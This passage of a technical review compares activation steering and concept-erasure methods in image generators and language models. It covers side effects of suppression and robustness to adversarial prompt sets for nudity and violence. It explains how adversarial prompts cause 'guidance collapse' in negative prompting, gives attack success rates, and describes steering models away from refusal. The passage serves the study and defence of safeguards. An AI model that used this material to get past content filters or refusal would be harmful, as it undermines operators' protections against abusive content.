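The text and image vectors for a concept are related but not identical, and some transferred without being related at all. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for near and far had a cosine of only 0.03, yet recovery was 85 percent on images and 96 percent on text. Emu3.5's text and image vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour, but its text vectors still steered pictures. Across the three models, higher cosines were only moderately associated with better transfer (rank correlation 0.38). As with steering vectors made from different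 types of prompt, two quite different directions can produce the same behaviour. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the model has one shared direction for the concept.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at concepts that belong mainly to language or to vision. A vector for formal language gave people in UniAR's pictures more formal clothes. A vector for low resolution, built from blurred and sharp pictures, made UniAR write shorter texts with expressions of confusion. A vector from English to French made buildings look French and unintentionally made people look more feminine. An operator who makes a vector from text can't tell from the text alone what else it will change in a picture.

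### How far the evidence reaches

According to Zeng and colleagues, an earlier study by Wang and Li (2026) reported that text vectors transferred well to images but image vectors had little effect on text. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li mainly tested BAGEL, a model with largely separate weights for language and image generation, made both kinds of vector from text inputs, and looked at short answers to questions instead of free descriptions.

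The newer results are also asymmetric, with an average recovery of 104 percent on images and 68 percent on text. Poor image vectors probably explain some of this gap. They would raise the image figure, because transferred text vectors are compared against them, and lower the text figure, because they are the vectors being transferred. In UniAR, whose image vectors are strong, the gap was smaller in the middle layers and reversed in the early ones, where recovery was 82 percent on images and 96 percent on text.

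Other experiments suggest that some mechanisms are shared and others separate. *text steers vision* reports that vectors made only from text improved how well models understood pictures, by 15.8 percent on spatial reasoning and 34.2 percent on counting. But *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found that when researchers corrected a fact through text, most of the correction never reached the part of the model that generates images. In *The Narrow Gate* (2025), models trained from the start to generate both text and images passed most visual information to the text through a single token after the picture. These findings don't necessarily conflict with successful steering, because a corrected fact has to pass between parts of the model, whereas Zeng and colleagues added their vectors directly to the tokens they wanted to change.

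The largest gap for safety is that none of the eight concepts is nudity, violence, refusal or dishonesty. Zeng and colleagues hope that an intervention that makes a model's text safer would also make its images safer, but they didn't test one. Refusal may be a particularly poor candidate for this kind of transfer, since it is a way of responding to a request and has no obvious visual form.

Most deployed image generators and language models also don't share weights. An operator who runs FLUX beside a separate chatbot can use the same procedure on both, but has to make and test a vector for each. Some companies have begun to generate images and text with the same network, which would make shared vectors more useful. Even there, the results for size and left-right position suggest that every concept should be tested in both directions before anyone relies on a transferred vector.

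## What else changes when one concept is suppressed

Zeng and colleagues built a vector to turn English into French, but it also made people in pictures look more feminine. Side effects like this can have several causes, the simplest of which is that two directions overlap.

Suppose an operator removes the direction (1, 0), and a neighbouring concept lies along (0.6, 0.8). The removal changes an activation that expresses only the neighbour from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The activation's component along the neighbour's direction falls from $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$ to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so the neighbour loses 36 percent of its signal.

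If the cosine between the two directions is $c$ and the removal strength is $\beta$, the neighbour keeps $1 - \beta c^2$ of its signal. At strength 2, which reverses the concept's component, the neighbour in the example (cosine 0.6) keeps 0.28, while a more distant concept with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 0.98. Projection should therefore mostly harm closely related concepts. Subtracting a fixed vector of length 1 instead leaves $1 - c$, which is 0.40 for the neighbour and 0.90 for the distant concept, so the distant concept loses more than it does under projection.

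CASteer, the image method of Gaintseva and colleagues, changes only patches that contain some of the unwanted concept. That doesn't protect the neighbouring concept here, because its component of 0.6 along the unwanted concept's direction looks the same as a moderate amount of the unwanted concept.

### Objects and painters

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, measured this kind of damage for their method TraSCE, a negative prompt strengthened against adversarial prompts. They repeated the object test that Gandikota and colleagues had used for ESD, suppressing ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. The table also includes RECE, another method that edits the weights without training:

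| Method | Suppressed object recognised | Other nine recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Negative prompt | 19.4% | 56.9% |
| TraSCE | 0.06% | 55.8% |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE (weight edit) | 2.6% | 79.8% |
| RECE (weight edit) | 0.3% | 78.5% |

TraSCE removed the target almost completely, but accuracy on the other objects fell by 22 points. An ordinary negative prompt did nearly as much damage and removed much less of the target. The two weight edits did no damage on average, but Jain and colleagues point out that both use an explicit list of concepts to preserve. An operator can't count on the same result for unlisted objects.

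Suppressing chain saws with TraSCE lowered accuracy on the other nine objects to 49.7 percent. Those objects include churches, golf balls and a breed of dog, so overlap between similar objects doesn't fully explain these losses. A likelier cause is that a negative prompt pushes hard even on pictures that are very unlikely to show a chain saw. The classifier is also biased, and tends to detect parachutes in aerial scenes that contain none.

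Painters' styles overlap more obviously. Jain and colleagues suppressed Van Gogh and had GPT-4o name the artist, both for pictures in Van Gogh's style and for pictures in the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio:

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other styles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100% | 94.9% |
| UCE | 80% | 91.1% |
| RECE | 75% | 92.4% |
| SAFREE | 52.6% | 78.5% |
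| Negative prompt | 47.4% | 82.7% |
| TraSCE | 41.2% | 85.3% |

The weight edits mostly preserved the other painters' styles, but they also left most of Van Gogh's style in place. The three inference-time methods removed more of his style and damaged the others more. SAFREE did worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where the two figures were 35 and 85 percent. The differences in the first column may mean little, because each figure probably rests on about 20 pictures. 52.6 percent corresponds to 10 out of 19, and 41.2 percent to 7 out of 17.

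When Jain and colleagues suppressed the style of Kelly McKernan, a living artist, none of the methods reduced GPT-4o's recognition of other modern styles by more than 4 points. But GPT-4o recognised those styles only 67 percent of the time before suppression, so this test could easily have missed some damage.

They also give two examples of how suppressing a concept affects a closely related one. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE distorted a sloth in a bow tie when "koala" was suppressed, and noticeably altered the moon when "Sun" was suppressed. TraSCE left both nearly unchanged. Each example is a single picture, and the two seem inconsistent with the 22-point loss in the object test.

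### Why average FID can hide the damage

Jain and colleagues describe TraSCE's effect on general image quality as small. When they used TraSCE to suppress nudity, FID on captions of everyday scenes rose from 16.71 to 17.41. They give no FID for the object test, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but FID could easily miss that kind of damage.

FID compares averages over a whole set of pictures. Suppose 2 percent of the captions mention dogs, and an intervention shifts the average features of the dog pictures by a distance $D$ without changing the rest. The average of the whole set then shifts by only $0.02D$. FID squares this distance, so the shift contributes $0.0004D^2$ to the FID between the steered and unsteered sets. If FID were computed on the dog pictures alone, the shift would contribute $D^2$, which is 2,500 times as much.

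FID also doesn't use the prompts, and when the reference images are real photographs, a change in the generated images can even improve the score by accident. One variant of TraSCE that Jain and colleagues rejected scored 16.51, slightly better than the unmodified generator.

Gaintseva and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of MidSteer by computing FID separately for each concept. They compared steered pictures with unsteered ones, so an FID of zero means no change. The table shows the results of erasing chihuahuas from SDXL at strength 2, using plain projection or LEACE. The CLIP scores measure how well the pictures match the concept in the first column.

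| Pictures of | CLIP score, unsteered | CLIP score, projection | CLIP score, LEACE | FID, projection | FID, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 75.9 | 47.6 | 47.4 | – | – |
| Dog | 66.3 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 155.5 | 61.1 |
| Cat | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 | 31.4 |
| Wolf | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
| Muffin | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| Legislator | 60.8 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

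Suppressing chihuahuas with plain projection almost removed ordinary dogs too. Their score of 54.1 is close to the 52.5 that unsteered pictures of dogs get for "muffin", which they don't contain. Legislators and muffins were almost unaffected, as their overlap with chihuahuas predicts. LEACE removed chihuahuas just as thoroughly but did far less harm to dogs and cats, so the choice of method, rather than unavoidable overlap, caused much of the damage.

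Cartoon characters followed the same pattern. When Gaintseva and colleagues erased Snoopy by projection at strength 2, the score for Mickey Mouse fell from 73.1 to 65.2 and the score for SpongeBob from 75.1 to 71.0, while Pikachu's didn't change. With LEACE, Mickey's score fell only to 71.0 and SpongeBob's to 73.3.

### The same erasure in language models

Gaintseva and colleagues ran the same comparison on text, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of model using one procedure. They steered the output of every self-attention layer and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 10 for how much of the requested subject it contained. These are the scores after they erased horses at strength 3:

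| Answers about | Llama 2 7B, unsteered | Projection | LEACE | Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 8.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Cows | 8.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Dogs | 8.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Motorcycles | 8.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Legislators | 8.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Here projection harmed the models' handling of legislators about as much as their handling of cows. One likely reason is that projection, unlike LEACE, also removes the part of the average activation that lies along the direction, and every text shares that average. LEACE almost eliminated the damage in Qwen but only reduced it in Llama.

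Weaker steering spared the other subjects but barely suppressed horses. At strength 1, which in theory removes every linear trace of the concept from the steered outputs, both models still scored 8.5 or more for horses. The information probably came from the feed-forward layers and the prompt's own token vectors, which also add to a model's running sum and which this method doesn't steer. An operator who raises the strength to compensate may get worse answers on every subject.

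### Sixty-seven behaviours

Researchers have known for some time that steering has side effects. Gaintseva and colleagues cite an early example, Anthropic's 2024 case study on reducing social biases, *Evaluating Feature Steering*. But most studies have checked only a few side effects, chosen by hand.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) systematically measured the side effects of steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours of a chat assistant, including empathy, using analogies, asking for clarification, fixing code with the smallest possible change and detecting harmful intent. For each, they computed a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer of three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

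A behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear, and a request to sort a list, for example, gives no opportunity for empathy. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from angry customers to requests that might be harmful. They ran each prompt four times at each of five steering strengths, all low enough for the text to remain coherent. Steering 67 behaviours this way produced $67 \times 96 \times 20$, or about 128,000, answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

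For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the score for one against the strength of steering on the other. They used only vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, steering had a significant effect in 33 percent of the pairs in the smaller Gemma model, 49 percent in the larger one and 50 percent in Qwen. This amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour.

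The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly, which raised its score for initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering initiative in the same model changed 36 other behaviours, compared with 9 for steering the detection of harmful intent. A random direction moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce these effects.

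Most of the variation runs along one scale, from terse answers to elaborate ones with examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92, and steering towards initiative raised it by 0.91. Multiplying one number per vector (how much it expands or trims an answer's content) by one number per behaviour (how strongly it responds) reproduces about 64 percent of the variance in the effects.

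Ong and colleagues checked in two ways whether this pattern simply reflected the judge's tastes, such as giving longer answers higher marks for everything. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6 to 10 percent of the variance. Answer length accounted for at most 19 percent of the variance in the steering effects. The pattern therefore comes mainly from steering. It doesn't explain every effect, because roughly half of the significant ones, including many on safety behaviours in the Gemma models, stayed largely the same when the researchers removed it.

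The order of the effects is more reliable than their size. A second judge, from another model family, ranked the answers much as the first did (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed well enough to meet the standard set in advance for only four behaviours.

### Effects that run in opposite directions

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. If the overlap between their directions alone determined these effects, they would be equal, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty,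 but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. That may be because a thorough answer covers what is unknown, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of everything else.

No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair. Cosine similarity is the same from A to B as from B to A, so a forecast based on it has the same sign in both directions and gets one of them wrong. Ong and colleagues tried several versions of the measure, and the best explained at most 23 percent of the variance in the effects. They also found no sign that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much steering with it will change refusal.

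Their alternative uses a different vector for each role. A behaviour that an operator steers has a steering vector $v$. A behaviour that might change as a result has a *probe* $r$, a direction for recognising it in ordinary text at a later layer. A matrix $W$, fitted to the activations of unsteered answers, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches the later one. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ is

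$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Steering concept A can raise concept B even when steering B lowers A. For example, suppose that $W$ changes nothing, the steering vectors are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, and the probes are $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.4, 1)$. Steering A then raises B by 0.4, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so an operator who relied on it would expect no effect in either direction.

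Fitting the matrix and the probes took at most 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with 128,000 for measuring the effects directly. Ong and colleagues then ranked the side effects of behaviours they had left out. Their forecasts correlated with the measurements at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91, so the method leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

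For the tenth of cases in which it predicted the largest effects, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity got 66 to 75 percent right on the cases it flagged itself, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods could have been chance. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but it can still get most directions right because only a minority of pairs have opposite signs. The forecast's better-supported advantages are its better ranking and its coverage of behaviours for which no steering vector works.

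A simpler method can predict the *size* of an effect. Some behaviours change easily whatever the operator steers, and a behaviour's average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. An operator must first measure some side effects to calculate those averages, but could then check the most sensitive behaviours after any new intervention.

### Making the smallest change

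If side effects come from disturbing other features, a method could look for the change that disturbs them least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a method called COAST. For an activation $h$ that steering changes to $x$, they define collateral damage as the average squared change along all other feature directions $f$:

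$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x - h))^2\big] = (x - h)^T\, \Sigma\, (x - h)$$

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the matrix $\Sigma$ from how activations vary and coincide in ordinary text. COAST then searches for the $x$ that does the least damage while aligning with the target direction by a chosen amount and having the same length as $h$.

The best change isn't always the most direct one. Suppose steering has to raise the first coordinate by 0.6, and two other features matter. One depends on the second coordinate, and the other on the sum of the two. The direct change, (0.6, 0), moves the sum by 0.6, for a total squared damage of 0.36. The change (0.6, −0.3) moves each feature by only 0.3, so the damage is $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. Lowering the second coordinate partly compensates for raising the first. (This example ignores the condition on length.)

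Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models away from refusal, so a high attack success rate indicates that the steering worked. They measured the loss of accuracy with 100 questions from each of six standard tests. At the same attack success rate, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with the usual method of adding a vector. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4 percent.

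Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length and not from $\Sigma$. A simpler method, Slerp, rotates the activation straight towards the target and also keeps its length, but treats all other directions alike. The table gives averages over a range of steering strengths:

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
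| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The gain for Llama 3.2 3B is the only result larger than a small fluctuation, and it is just 2 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST's step-by-step search sometimes misses the best solution, which finer tuning might fix.

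The paper's damage score also rose as accuracy fell in all six tests, with correlations below −0.9. This is weaker support for the score than it seems, because most of the points compared came from the same interventions at different strengths. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would have correlated well.

MidSteer applies the same principle of least disturbance to replacing one concept with another, where its gains over simpler methods are larger. At the standard strength for turning horses into motorcycles, plain reflection changed pictures of cows by an FID of 42.7, compared with 23.9 for MidSteer. For turning violence into peace in SDXL, a moderate setting of MidSteer gave a violence score of 12.5 and an FID of 101.5. The strongest setting of plain reflection left more violence (20.8) and changed the pictures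 more (an FID of 122.2).

But the guarantee of least disturbance applies to only one strength, and operators can set a higher one. At 1.5 times its standard strength, plain reflection also turned cows into motorcycles. Their score for "cow" fell from 72.7 to 52.4, and their score for "motorcycle" rose from 41.5 to 66.2. MidSteer did the same at three times its standard strength. The guarantee also covers squared changes in the activations, not changes in behaviour. Neither group measured whether its method reduces the side effects that Ong and colleagues mapped.

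### Which damage a user would notice

In the image tests, steering vectors severely damaged a narrow set of other concepts, mostly things that look like the target. A generator with chihuahuas erased produces obviously wrong images of dogs but normal images of legislators. An operator can therefore list the concepts likely to be damaged in advance and test each one. Negative prompts are the exception, since they harmed objects with no obvious resemblance to the target. Subtler losses, such as a weaker imitation of Caravaggio's style, are visible only to people who know his work.

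Language models can fail just as visibly under strong steering, as Llama did when it lost the ability to write about legislators. At strengths that keep the text coherent, the harm is broad but mild. The typical effect Ong and colleagues report, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, is the difference between the strongest steering against a behaviour and the strongest steering towards it. Compared with an unsteered model, a user would typically see about half that change. Nobody could detect a change this small in a single answer, and users rarely have the unsteered answer to compare it with.

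A small loss of candour about uncertainty could still matter across millions of conversations, and an operator wouldn't know to look for it from the resemblance between concepts. Few people who wanted clearer explanations of policy would have thought to check whether the model had started volunteering suggestions. Standard exams wouldn't reveal such changes either, because they test whether an answer is correct, not how the model gives it.

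## Do steered image generators withstand adversarial prompts?

Side effects matter to people who use a generator as intended. Other users want the forbidden content, and if a company hosts the generator, they have to look for a prompt that produces it despite the steering.

### Prompt sets and scoring

Most tests use fixed sets of adversarial prompts that other researchers have released. The four standard sets for nudity are Ring-A-Bell (95 prompts in each of three lengths), MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts), P4D (151) and UnlearnDiffAtk (142). Researchers made the first two without using the attacked model's weights, but used the weights to make the last two. Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on all four sets and on I2P, whose prompts came from ordinary users. Many adversarial prompts are mostly random-looking text, and they needn't name the concept.

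An attack counts as successful if the detector NudeNet finds exposed body parts in the picture. Jain and colleagues, who made the broadest comparison, used an older version of NudeNet for Ring-A-Bell than for the other adversarial sets. The newer version also counts buttocks and bare male chests, so their results allow a fair comparison of methods on the same set, but not of one set with another.

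### Guidance collapse

A negative prompt works through the difference between two noise predictions, one for the user's prompt and one for the negative prompt. An adversarial prompt can make this difference very small, even if the two texts have no words in common. Let $\delta$ be the size of the difference. Then

$$e = e(\text{negative}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{negative})]$$

$$\lVert e - e(\text{negative}) \rVert = s\,\lVert e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{negative}) \rVert = s\,\delta$$

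The second line measures how far guidance moves the result from the forbidden concept's noise prediction. As $\delta$ approaches zero, this distance vanishes and only $e(\text{negative})$ remains. The sampler then generates roughly what it would have generated if the user had typed the list of forbidden concepts as the prompt. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse.

For example, suppose that in one coordinate the network predicts 1.0 for the negative prompt, 1.05 for the adversarial prompt and 0 without any text. With $s = 7.5$, the standard rule gives $1.0 + 7.5 \times 0.05 = 1.375$, which is higher than the concept's own value of 1.0. Raising $s$ to 20 would increase the result to 2.0. When Jain and colleagues raised the scale from 7.5 to 20, the success rate of the medium-length Ring-A-Bell prompts rose from 28.4 to 49.5 percent, and FID worsened from 18.33 to 25.33.

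The first part of their remedy, TraSCE, is to start from the prediction made without any text:

$$e = e(\text{none}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{negative})]$$

In the example, this gives $0 + 7.5 \times 0.05 = 0.375$. If the two predictions are identical, the sampler draws a picture as if there were no prompt. Ahn and colleagues define negative guidance by the same formula, and earlier researchers had used it to combine several prompts in one picture. Jain and colleagues added an explanation of why it makes a better defence. Against the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, this change alone lowered the attack's success rate from 34.7 to 11.6 percent.

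### A correction for suspicious prompts

The adversarial prompt still has some influence through the remaining difference, so TraSCE also nudges the unfinished picture $x$ at every step to make that difference smaller:

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\,\nabla_x L, \qquad L = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With the new starting point, a small difference means that the adversarial prompt hardly affects the picture, even though a small difference caused the original problem. If the nudge reduces the difference in the example from 0.05 to 0.01, and the prediction without text stays at 0, the guided value falls from 0.375 to 0.075.

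A harmless prompt would lose its influence in the same way, so the correction has to depend on how suspicious the prompt is. The exponential factor $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$ therefore scales the correction. For $\sigma = 1$, the setting for nudity, this factor is 0.88 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $\delta = 3$, so prompts that the model treats very differently from the negative prompt are almost unaffected.

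The difference is an imperfect sign of an attack. Jain and colleagues found that it was below 1.0 in 39 percent of adversarial cases and 10 percent of harmless ones, so relying on it would miss many attacks and flag some harmless prompts. They also tried using the new formula below a fixed cut-off and ordinary guidance above it. With a cut-off of 1.5, 8.4 percent of the medium-length Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded. A cut-off of 3 stopped them all but worsened FID to 25.18. The gradual correction did better overall, with 2.1 percent of the prompts succeeding and an FID of 17.41.

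Another option is to push the image away from whatever NudeNet detects. Jain and colleagues added this to a standard negative prompt. The combination stopped as many of the medium-length prompts as the gradual correction did, but its FID was 51.67 instead of 18.45.

The full method is slow because it calculates a gradient at every step. On one graphics card, generating an image took 14.3 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for a standard negative prompt and 6.8 seconds for TraSCE without the nudges.

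### Steering and erasure on the same prompts

Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with other ways of suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including three fine-tuning methods not yet described in this report. Concept Ablation trains the generator to treat the concept like a harmless substitute, MACE combines fine-tuning with a formula that edits the cross-attention weights, and SalUn changes the weights that matter most for the concept. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity, using the shortest prompts for Ring-A-Bell. FID was measured on images generated from harmless captions.

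| Method | Type | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 17.8 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | Steering | 4.0 | 91.6 | 65.7 | 68.2 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | Steering | 1.7 | 42.1 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| SAFREE | Steering | 1.5 | 55.8 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
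| Negative prompt | Steering | 0.7 | 34.7 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.3 |
| TraSCE | Steering | 0.5 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 17.4 |
| UCE | Weight edit | 0.9 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| RECE | Weight edit | 0.7 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 2.9 | 35.8 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Concept Ablation | Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 89.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 24.1 |
| MACE | Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
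| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

Neither steering nor changing the weights is consistently more robust. Safe Latent Diffusion (steering, at its Medium setting) and Concept Ablation (fine-tuning) both barely helped against Ring-A-Bell. Fine-tuning with ESD was about as robust as an ordinary negative prompt on that set, but much more robust on MMA-Diffusion. The best fine-tuning methods outperformed the best steering method overall, though SalUn badly damaged image quality. MACE and AdvUnlearn preserved quality much better, but their images matched harmless prompts less closely than TraSCE's did, with CLIP scores of 0.287 and 0.286, compared with 0.299 for TraSCE and 0.304 for the unmodified model.

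TraSCE's two percent on Ring-A-Bell is two pictures out of 95, so its difference from MACE and AdvUnlearn there could easily be chance. It really is weaker than MACE on MMA-Diffusion, where 166 of 1,000 prompts succeeded against TraSCE and 5 against MACE. If a user tried ten prompts drawn at random from that set, at least one would succeed about 84 percent of the time with TraSCE and 5 percent of the time with MACE.

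Results on ordinary prompts poorly predicted results under attack. Every safeguard in the table kept nudity to 4 percent or less on I2P. MACE did worse than a negative prompt on I2P but was far more robust on the adversarial sets. A developer who tested only with I2P might choose Concept Ablation over MACE.

The weak result for Safe Latent Diffusion at Max is puzzling, because at that setting its formula is nearly the same as the first part of TraSCE. It let through 42.1 percent of the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 11.6 percent for the first part of TraSCE. Momentum might explain some of the gap. The text that defines the concept might too, since TraSCE's lists only words for nudity, while the default text for Safe Latent Diffusion lists twenty kinds of harm. The experimental set-ups may also differ, because Jain and colleagues took the Ring-A-Bell figures for Safe Latent Diffusion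 from the paper that introduced the prompts.

### Violence and a newer generator

Violence was much harder to suppress. Jain and colleagues tested 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, and the Q16 classifier flagged 99.6 percent of the pictures made without a safeguard. It flagged 94.8 percent with a negative prompt, 50.0 percent with TraSCE and 40.4 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion at Max. The methods that change the weights did worse than TraSCE and Safe Latent Diffusion, with 86.0 percent flagged for ESD, 89.2 for RECE, 89.8 for UCE and 100 for Concept Ablation. This reverses the usual order, but the comparison didn't include MACE or AdvUnlearn. Jain and colleagues treat these results as only indicative because violence is loosely defined and the classifier makes mistakes.

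They also tested TraSCE on FLUX.1-dev:

| Prompt set | No safeguard | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts | 83.2% | 9.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| P4D | 49.0% | 2.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 23.9% | 2.1% |

FID worsened slightly, from 20.41 to 21.41, and the CLIP score stayed the same. The low rate for MMA-Diffusion without a safeguard suggests that these prompts don't transfer well to FLUX, so TraSCE had less to stop. On the I2P prompts, TraSCE reduced nudity detections from 605 to 10. UCE, the closest competitor that changes the weights, left 173 and worsened FID to 30.71. TraSCE increased the time per picture from 29.6 to 47.6 seconds.

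### Steering through activations

*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) steers the text encoder instead of the noise prediction. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations, runs a description of nudity through it to find the matching features, and subtracts those features from the representation of the user's prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, attacks then succeeded 9.5 percent of the time with the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, 6.0 percent with MMA-Diffusion, 2.0 percent with P4D and 2.1 percent with UnlearnDiffAtk.

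Kim and Ghadiyaram's method averaged 4.3 percent over the four sets, counting the three lengths of Ring-A-Bell as one set, compared with 5.8 percent for TraSCE and 1.7 percent for MACE. It did better than TraSCE on the largest set but worse on Ring-A-Bell, and it was about five times faster. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts, so its low rate on I2P (0.36 percent) is weak evidence, but the adversarial sets are a fairer test.

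CASteer, the cross-attention method of Gaintseva and colleagues, also did well on I2P in newer generators. It reduced the number of detected body parts from 282 to 26 in SDXL and from 91 to 2 in SANA. Gaintseva and colleagues call the I2P prompts adversarial because they evoke nudity without naming it. But the users who wrote them weren't trying to defeat a safeguard, so good results on I2P don't guarantee robustness to attacks designed to do so.

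The CASteer paper also tests indirect requests, which describe Mickey Mouse without naming him. People compared the results with those of SPM, a method that adds small trained components to the generator. In 84 percent of 185 comparisons, they thought CASteer had removed Mickey better, and in 2 percent they preferred SPM. In the rest, they thought both had removed him completely. This shows that CASteer can detect a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it, which is necessary for resisting attacks but may not be enough.

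### How much the set-up matters

Different teams get very different results from the same methods. On MMA-Diffusion prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports attack success rates of 62.8 percent for ESD, 65.1 percent for RECE and 60.1 percent for SAFREE. Jain and colleagues found 12.7, 13.3 and 36.4 percent. The detector's threshold can't explain the gap, because *Decoupled Safety Control* used the stricter one, which should have flagged fewer pictures. The ranking also changes with the set-up. SAFREE did slightly better than ESD in *Decoupled Safety Control* but much worse in Jain and colleagues' tests.

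Jain and colleagues couldn't reproduce Yoon and colleagues' full table of results for SAFREE, so they ran the method again. They also point out that some earlier papers used different versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts. Small differences between papers' results therefore mean little compared with large improvements within one set-up. The add-on in *Decoupled Safety Control* lowered the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1 to 16.7 percent for SAFREE and from 88.1 to 16.9 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion.

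### Attacks adapted to the safeguard

A fixed set tests whether a safeguard stops prompts that somebody made earlier, usually for a different target. A determined attacker would search for prompts that work against the safeguard actually in use. Li and colleagues ran the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks afresh against each erased model when they tested their own erasure method, AEGIS. The next table sets their success rates beside those of Jain and colleagues for the released prompts:

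| Method | P4D, released | P4D, adapted | UnlearnDiffAtk, released | UnlearnDiffAtk, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 98.7% | 100% | 69.7% | 100% |
| ESD | 9.3% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 73.2% |
| UCE | 29.9% | 93.6% | 9.9% | 79.6% |
| RECE | 21.8% | 87.3% | 5.6% | 72.5% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

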